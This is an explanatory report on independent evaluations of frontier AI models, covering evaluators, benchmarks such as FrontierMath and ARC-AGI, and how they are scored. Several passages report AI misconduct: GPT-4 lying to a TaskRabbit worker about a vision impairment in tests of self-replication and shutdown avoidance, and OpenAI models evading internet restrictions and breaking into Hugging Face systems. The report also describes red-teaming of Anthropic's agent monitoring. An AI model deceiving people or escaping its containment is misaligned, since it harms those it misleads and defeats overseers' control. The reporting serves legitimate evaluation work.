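# Independent evaluations of reasoning and tool use in frontier AI models

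## What is an independent evaluation of a frontier model, and who carries it out?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these are the newest models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, and a few rivals. An independent evaluation is a test of such a model by an organisation outside the company that built it. Nonprofits, government institutes, university groups and commercial firms carry out these evaluations, and some are much more independent of the AI companies than others.

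Developers also test their own models, often in more depth than an outsider can. But a developer also decides which of its scores to publish and how to obtain them, including what instructions the model gets, how long it may work, and how many attempts count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that the most capable models are among the least transparent. It also cites cases in which models did worse in outside tests than in their developers' own.

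In 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI suspected differences in test settings but could not identify them, because testers often leave out details such as the prompt, the text they gave the model. Such gaps can arise without anyone cheating. A reader who wants to compare two companies' models needs someone to run both in the same way, and neither company is well placed to do this.

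### One task, from instruction to score

In this field, reasoning means working through steps to an answer. Current models often write out the steps first, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. Tool use means getting things done through other software. A language model on its own only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, such as running code or changing a booking. A model that acts through tools in a loop, receiving the result of each action before the next, is an agent. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and sets limits, for instance on the number of calls.

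In an invented example, the harness instructs the model to move Ms Okafor's dental check-up from Tuesday to the first suitable slot on Thursday afternoon, and to change nothing else. It also describes three tools, which look up a patient's appointments, list free slots and move an appointment. The model needs the appointment's number, so it writes a call to the look-up tool with the name Okafor. The software runs the search and returns appointment 4417, on Tuesday at 10:00 for 30 minutes. The model then requests Thursday afternoon's free slots and receives 14:00, 14:45 and 16:00. It tries to move the appointment to 14:00, but the booking system returns an error because that gap is only 20 minutes long. The model tries 14:45, the system accepts, and the model writes a closing message saying the check-up is now on Thursday at 14:45.

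Then a checker, often a short program, inspects the outcome. In this example it checks the appointment book rather than the model's closing message, and tests for three things: check-up 4417 is on Thursday at 14:45, the Tuesday 10:00 slot is empty, and nothing else has changed. The model gets the point only if all three are true. A model that reported success after the error message, or made room by moving another patient, would get nothing.

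A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The main result is usually the share that the model got right. The score can also depend on how the answers are formatted. Epoch AI recorded 15% or less for three older models on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would earn 25%, because the models had not put their answers in the required form.

Many benchmark authors keep some of their tasks in a private test set so that nobody can train a model on them. The secrecy is rarely complete when testing frontier models, because evaluators usually have to send the tasks to computers that the developer controls. ARC Prize, a nonprofit whose ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles and small games, therefore calls the tasks it uses to test commercial models "semi-private". It requires the companies to agree not to retain these tasks, and it releases a new version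 of the benchmark roughly once a year.

### Building, running and verifying

The phrase "evaluated on" can refer to three different jobs, and an organisation may do one of them or all three.

Building a benchmark means writing the tasks, determining the correct answers and setting the scoring rule. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the work and became the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch AI acknowledges in *What is Epoch* that this arrangement has reduced confidence in OpenAI's FrontierMath scores.

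Running models on a benchmark is separate work from building it and needs its own budget. Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings across models, runs most of them 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and publishes the transcripts where copyright and secrecy allow. ARC Prize makes a single run and spends at most $10,000 on it. The company Artificial Analysis combines results into an index, the current version of which covers nine evaluations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Developers also run benchmarks themselves, so when a launch announcement quotes a score on an outside group's benchmark, that group may have built the test but had no part in running it.

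Verifying means checking a score that somebody else has reported. ARC Prize does not treat self-reported scores as comparable, because the people reporting them choose different data and write different prompts. When an outside researcher submits an exceptional result, ARC Prize's staff review the code, run it on hidden tasks and compare that score with the one on the public tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, the two scores must be within 3 percentage points of each other. A wide gap would suggest that the author had tuned the program to the public tasks.

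Published tables of results often mix these jobs, so a score on an independent organisation's website does not always come from an independent evaluation. Epoch AI's website, for example, lists scores from its own runs beside scores it has collected from official leaderboards, and it relies on the people who maintain those leaderboards to have checked them.

### Who the evaluators are

The British government's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Most of its work was published under the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).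 According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its mandate covers national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and comparisons between American and foreign systems.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Private evaluators seldom get as much access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, an overview from January 2026, described outside assessors' access as "mostly public-level", with a few deeper pilots.

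Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) concentrates on agents. It relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Epoch AI has a wider mix of income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, alongside projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

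The commercial evaluators have customers. Artificial Analysis offers custom benchmarking and advice alongside its free rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Scale Labs, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, maintains more than 20 benchmarks and has tested over 100 models. To protect its rankings, it lists a model only if the model's maker had not encountered the test prompts before.

| Evaluator | Kind | What it tests | Who pays |
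|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Agents on long computer tasks; developers' internal safeguards | Donors; a small European AI Office contract |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Mathematics, science, coding | Grants and donations; paid projects, some for AI developers |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Nonprofit | Puzzles and games new to the model | Individuals, foundations and AI labs |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | Expert-level questions and freelance jobs, in benchmarks built with Scale AI | Mainly philanthropy |
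| UK AISI | Government | Security risks, including cyber skills; safeguards | British government |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Government | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | US government |
| Princeton University groups | University | Coding and other agent tasks | Research grants and university funds |
| Stanford University groups | University | Language models on many benchmarks; yearly survey of results | Research grants, university funds and donors |
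| Artificial Analysis | Company | Knowledge work, coding, science, general knowledge | Customers |
| Scale AI | Company | Reasoning, tool use, coding, remote work | Its own business, which includes selling data to AI developers |

### From the first tests to work inside the companies

Outside testing of this kind began with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR dates its report on them to 17 March 2023, when its team was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC, which is unrelated to the ARC Prize). The team tested whether a model could sustain itself without human help by copying itself to new machines, acquiring money and avoiding shutdown.

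OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the GPT-4 part of the test. ARC put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud computer with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. Tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

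ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. However, it never had access to the final GPT-4 that OpenAI released to the public, which handled longer texts and solved problems better, and so improved on some of the limitations that had held the earlier versions back. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). OpenAI itself wrote that a reliable judgement would need both the final model and fine-tuning. The test was a useful first attempt, but it is rather weak evidence about the released model.

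The next report on METR's list, on GPT-4o, came almost 17 months later, in August 2024. Nine more followed in 2025. Of the 15 reports up to September 2026, METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Anyone can download the weights of these models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and test them without permission. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

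Only two of the 15 reports date from 2026, one on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. By then METR was also examining the developers themselves. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's written assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, and in March 2026 it published a second such review, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Why donate?* outlines a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger that AI agents inside the companies might escape the companies' control. In October 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

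A benchmark, however good its tasks, cannot show what a developer's own agents are doing on the company's network, or whether anyone would notice if the agents misbehaved. Most outside evaluators get almost no information about this because they reach the model through an API, the same kind of connection that paying customers' software uses. An API is enough to test whether the model can solve a problem or complete a booking.

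*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with an incident at OpenAI. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weakness was partly in the containment around the models, which a test through an API would not have examined. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Even there, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

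In an earlier, more successful visit in March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that such work should be continuous, and that evaluators should have access like that of the company's own risk staff, as inspectors in nuclear power and banking already do. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still described independent evaluation as depending on the goodwill of a few companies.

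## How is reasoning tested with hard questions that have one right answer?

Evaluators who can reach a model only through an API can still test it with hard questions that experts have already answered. They compare the model's final answers with the experts' and count the matches. Grading is cheap and fast because nobody has to read the model's reasoning, but this also means a model can get full marks with bad reasoning. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, which researchers call saturation, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

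### From multiple choice to questions chosen because models fail them

GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions on which Anthropic and Epoch AI got different scores, is an early example that is now saturated. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) hired people who had PhDs, or were close to finishing one, to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, as did three highly educated people from other fields, who could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each one. The experts got 65% right and the outsiders got 34%, which is not far above chance. Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

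GPT-4 scored 39% on the main GPQA set in 2023. By the end of 2025, outside evaluators had recorded scores above 90% for the leading models on the Diamond subset. That leaves fewer than 20 questions on which those models can differ, and some of those may be flawed.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam to be harder and much broader. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for a $500,000 prize pool by writing questions in more than 100 subjects. Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models, and questions the models could answer were rejected, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple choice. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went on to human reviewers. The final public set has 2,500 questions.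 About a quarter are multiple-choice. The others need a short exact answer, and a separate language model judges whether the tested model's answer matches the official one. The organisers also hold back a private set.

The first models tested all scored below 10%, but the organisers had already used several of them to filter out questions those models could answer. These scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the models knew, and comparing them with later models' scores somewhat exaggerates the progress since. The filter is also more likely to keep questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that solves one correctly appears to fail. In the organisers' own runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% in mid-2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 38% that November.

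Humanity's Last Exam produces a second number, the calibration error, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model must state with each answer how likely it is to be right, from 0 to 100%. The evaluators sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right. If group *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c_b* and accuracy *a_b*, then

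$$\text{calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(c_b-a_b)^2}$$

A model that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 10% of the time has an error of 80 percentage points. The first models had errors above 70 points. This can matter more to a user than the score, since a model that is often wrong but reports its uncertainty is much easier to work with than one that always reports high confidence.

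### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath covers only mathematics, where an answer can be hard to guess but easy for a computer to check. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 with 300 problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped create, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under the rules in Glazer, Erdil and colleagues' *FrontierMath* (2024), each problem had to be new and have an answer that a program could check. A solver who skipped the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing that answer. Another mathematician then reviewed each problem.

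In one sample problem that Epoch AI published, the solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 for which the points (*x*, *y*) satisfying *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) form at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. For most polynomials, these points form just two pieces, the straight line *x* = *y* and one complicated curve. Further conditions (only odd powers, real coefficients, a first term of *x*¹⁹ and a last term of −19*x*) narrow the choice to a single polynomial. The solver submits the value of *p*(19).

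The solution uses trigonometry. A rescaled Chebyshev polynomial turns 2 cos θ into 2 cos 19θ for every angle θ. Because the cosine repeats, many angles share the same value of cos 19θ, and this splits the points into a line and nine ellipses. The polynomial also meets the other conditions, and *p*(19) is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

A 25-digit number is practically impossible to guess, and a computer can check it instantly. But the grader checks only the number. A full solution has to prove that no other polynomial fits, yet a solver who just tried the Chebyshev polynomial, because it is famous for this kind of behaviour, would get the same point.

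FrontierMath's problems come in four tiers. Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate work or mathematical olympiads, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early PhD. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Sina reports that professors and postdocs wrote most of Tier 4. Each spent several weeks on a small research project, then reduced the result to a question with a checkable answer.

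The current version of FrontierMath dates from June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Twelve of these are public, and Epoch AI's scores cover only the private ones unless it states otherwise.

During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code, with a limit of 30 seconds for each run. Its input and output together are limited to one million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. Once it reaches 660,000 tokens, it must submit its answer. The answer is a small Python function that returns a number or other mathematical object. The model gets one point for a correct result and none otherwise.

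### From under 2% to saturation

In November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao called the research-level problems extremely challenging and thought models might not be able to solve them for several years.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that by October 2025 various models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5, then a leading model, 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had failed to solve in 32 runs, and it solved none of them. This suggested that models of that generation could not solve many more problems even with more attempts, but newer models soon did. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored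 87% on Tiers 1–3 in Epoch AI's standard harness.

FrontierMath Tier 4 remained a useful test for about 14 months. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the top score was about 5%. That October, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in early 2026 (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

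Scores on the corrected version are much higher, partly because a model is unlikely to get credit for a problem whose official answer is wrong. The Decoder reports about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5, while Sina reports 90.2% for Fable 5. The private part of Tier 4 now has only 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 points, so the two Fable 5 figures differ by one problem.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, or 97.6%. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks GPT-6.1 Sol first with 100%, citing Epoch AI's data for a run on 29 September.

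### Does a correct answer show sound reasoning?

FrontierMath provides some evidence that a correct answer need not come from sound reasoning. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems, and Sina notes that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI reports that people who wrote problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved also complained of a lack of rigour and of numerical shortcuts they had not intended. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that in earlier attempts models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

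GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about and that made much of the intended work unnecessary. Using such a paper is a legitimate shortcut, as it would be for a human mathematician, but solving the problem this way does not show that the model could have done the skipped work itself.

In spring 2025, a high score on final answers was clearly a poor guide to whether some models could write a proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full written proofs. Experts marked the solutions as they would a student's. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model earned less than 5%, although several of these models did well on school competitions that require only a final number.

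The gap narrowed quickly that summer, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also grades full proofs (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

First Proof, a nonprofit run by mathematicians, has since tried the same thing with research problems, in batches of ten. In the first batch, in early 2026, an OpenAI model produced five proofs that appeared correct and Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent produced about six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Each solved several problems that the other could not. In June, the best model got six or seven right, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

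First Proof (2026) gave each system 24 hours to solve the ten problems in its third batch, with no human help. It subtracted marks for wrong answers so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting a wrong answer. Thirty experts met for two days in October 2026 to grade the anonymised solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the problems on its own, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine.

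Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 a month earlier. The gap between that score and its First Proof result doesn't measure how many of its correct answers rest on bad reasoning, because the problems were different and First Proof had only ten. Measuring that share directly would require grading the working behind correct FrontierMath answers, and so far there are only scattered comments from the people who wrote the problems. First Proof does show that the best models can now write correct proofs of research-level results more often than not, so their high final-answer scores probably reflect real ability.

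In the third batch, a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight (downloadable) model, made major errors in every solution it submitted. Epoch AI had estimated in May, from general benchmarks, that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leaders, but the reviewers rated this system below the leading model of the previous December. This is only one system in one harness, but it suggests that standard benchmarks may overstate some models' abilities much more than others'.

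The graders also found problems that an answer-checking program could not detect. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and generally found the writing weak.

### Problems that nobody has solved

As models neared top scores on the hardest exams, Epoch AI began testing them on questions whose answers nobody knew. FrontierMath: Open Problems began with a pilot in January 2026 and had grown to 50 problems by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of three mathematicians decides which are significant enough. Even in the lowest category, "moderately interesting", a problem must have been open for at least ten years, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The highest category is for problems whose solutions could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics.

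For some problems, a proposed answer is easy to check even if no one knows the answer beforehand. One problem in the set was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are far too many possible grids to search through, but a short program can check a finished one almost instantly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that every problem comes with such a program.

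The method favours problems that involve constructing something, especially in combinatorics and number theory, and leaves out many of the important questions in mathematics. Epoch AI's rough guess is that at least 10% of the benchmark's problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution.

Epoch AI tests new models on each problem four times, but publishes no percentage scores. It retires a problem once someone has solved it, because a later model could have learned the solution.

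Epoch AI has had difficulty deciding whether to credit solutions to AI or to humans. Its *FrontierMath* records that in August 2026 a team of three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix, which Epoch AI provisionally counted as an AI solution. In the same month it credited another solution to humans, because the people involved could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. Epoch AI later removed the first problem that AI solved from the benchmark because it decided the problem was not notable enough. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one participant counted three AI solutions among the 50 problems, mostly to the less interesting ones.

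FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, requires full proofs. The model must prove or disprove each of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, and it must do so in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This largely settles the objection about unsound reasoning, but proofs in Lean can be much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

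Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. In the same month, Astra solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems. Part of the difference comes from having to write in Lean, but most of it is probably because somebody had already solved every Tier 4 problem.

### Exams beside the proofs of autumn 2026

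On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That proof is stronger evidence of what AI can do than any exam score. But such a proof, which often requires a large budget and expert guidance, is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the missing figure a "denominator", the number of comparable problems on which AI could have succeeded.

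Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems that OpenAI's model attempted for its October release at about 4,000. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems in the release fully solved, or roughly 230, which is 6% of the attempts. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

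This is close to Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems, although the lists differ and OpenAI did not require a Lean proof for every result. Both figures will soon be out of date. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, many through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Exams with known answers are still useful for comparing models below the very best. LLM Reference lists 26 models on Tier 4, with scores from 0 to 100%, so the benchmark still separates most of them well. Someone choosing a cheaper model or judging how far an open-weight model has fallen behind can learn a lot from these scores, with the Kimi K3 result in mind.

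These tests can also track the cost of a given level of ability, even after scores stop rising. That cost can change quickly. Running an OpenAI model on ten First Proof problems cost $117 in the second batch and $36 in the third, where a newer model solved two more problems. If a new model misses problems on a saturated test that its predecessor could solve, it has probably got worse at mathematics.

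## How is reasoning tested in situations the model has never seen?

A mathematics exam tests both a model's knowledge and its reasoning, and the two are hard to separate. The puzzles and games in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI benchmarks contain no words and need no specialist knowledge. The designers try to make each one new to whoever attempts it, so the solver has to work out the rules on the spot.

The idea comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can obtain almost any skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A Go program that has played millions of games against itself can beat every human and still be unable to play anything else. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, or how little experience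 a system needs to become good at something new, given its prior knowledge.

For a fair comparison, people and machines should start with roughly the same knowledge. The ARC-AGI tasks therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes knowing that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things move with a purpose. The newest tasks contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go".

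### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of grids, which can be up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background, and some lines close into loops. The second grids are the same except that the black cells inside the loops are yellow. The new grid might have larger loops and a line that almost closes, and the solver must get every cell right. A person needs about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

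For years language models could hardly do these puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but the test used different puzzles.

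ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required several steps of reasoning or several rules at once. People take about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 public competition reached 24%. The puzzles remained difficult for models for little more than a year. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, with Anthropic's and Google's best models close behind.

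The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training aimed at the puzzles. Its paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how this could work without any leak. A developer has a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, the hidden test puzzles are no longer very new to the model. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours in the prompt, but it wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct ARC colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that affected its score.

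### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games made by ARC Prize's own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action per turn: pressing one of up to five keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. One public game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which a new player has to discover by trying things out.

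Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The studio used random play to check that luck would almost never beat the later levels. It also checked that the games differed enough from each other. If a single program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

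ARC Prize has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for its annual competition. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize deliberately left out many of the mechanics in the private ones. It never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

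ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, without instructions, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

The claim that "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is true only in the sense that some people finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games.

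### How the score works

Since Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, the score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it wins. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. If the baseline for level *l* is *h_l* and the model used *a_l* actions, the level score is

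$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. A model that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a cap. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on:

$$E=\frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

ARC Prize also caps *E* at the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on early levels cannot make up for failure on later ones. The final result is the average over all games.

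Suppose a model completes three levels of an invented five-level game and then gets stuck.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.28 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 2.28 / 15, or 15.2%. Completing the same three levels at exactly the human pace would have earned 6 / 15, or 40%.

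Each level's score is the square of the baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, so a model that finished every level of every game with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so any completed level is worth at least (1/5)², or 4%.

### The first results

ARC Prize recognises scores as official only if they are obtained on its hidden tasks through its own verification programme, ARC Prize Verified. Developers can display a badge for models that go through the programme. When ARC Prize announced it, the organisation also recruited a panel of outside academics, including the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, to audit the testing. Five AI labs began donating to the development of ARC-AGI-3 at the same time, and ARC Prize states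 that the money does not influence scores. A separate community leaderboard lists results that people report for their own harnesses, but ARC Prize does not normally check these results.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize reported a top score of 0.26% among frontier models, though the paper a month later listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

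The squared formula's penalty for slow play can't by itself explain the lowest of these scores. Each completed level scores at least 4%, so a model that finished every level, however inefficiently, would score at least 4% overall. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, so it completed at most about 11% of the levels, counted by weight.

### Two harnesses

OpenAI blamed the harness for much of this failure. A reasoning model writes a private chain of thought before each move, and ARC Prize's harness discarded it right after the move. The harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

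OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One preserves the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

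The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. ARC Prize first replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then conceded that general settings available to every API customer were acceptable, though harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were still off limits. He considered it tolerable for companies to use different settings if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

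ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company and requires the model to write down any information it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations.

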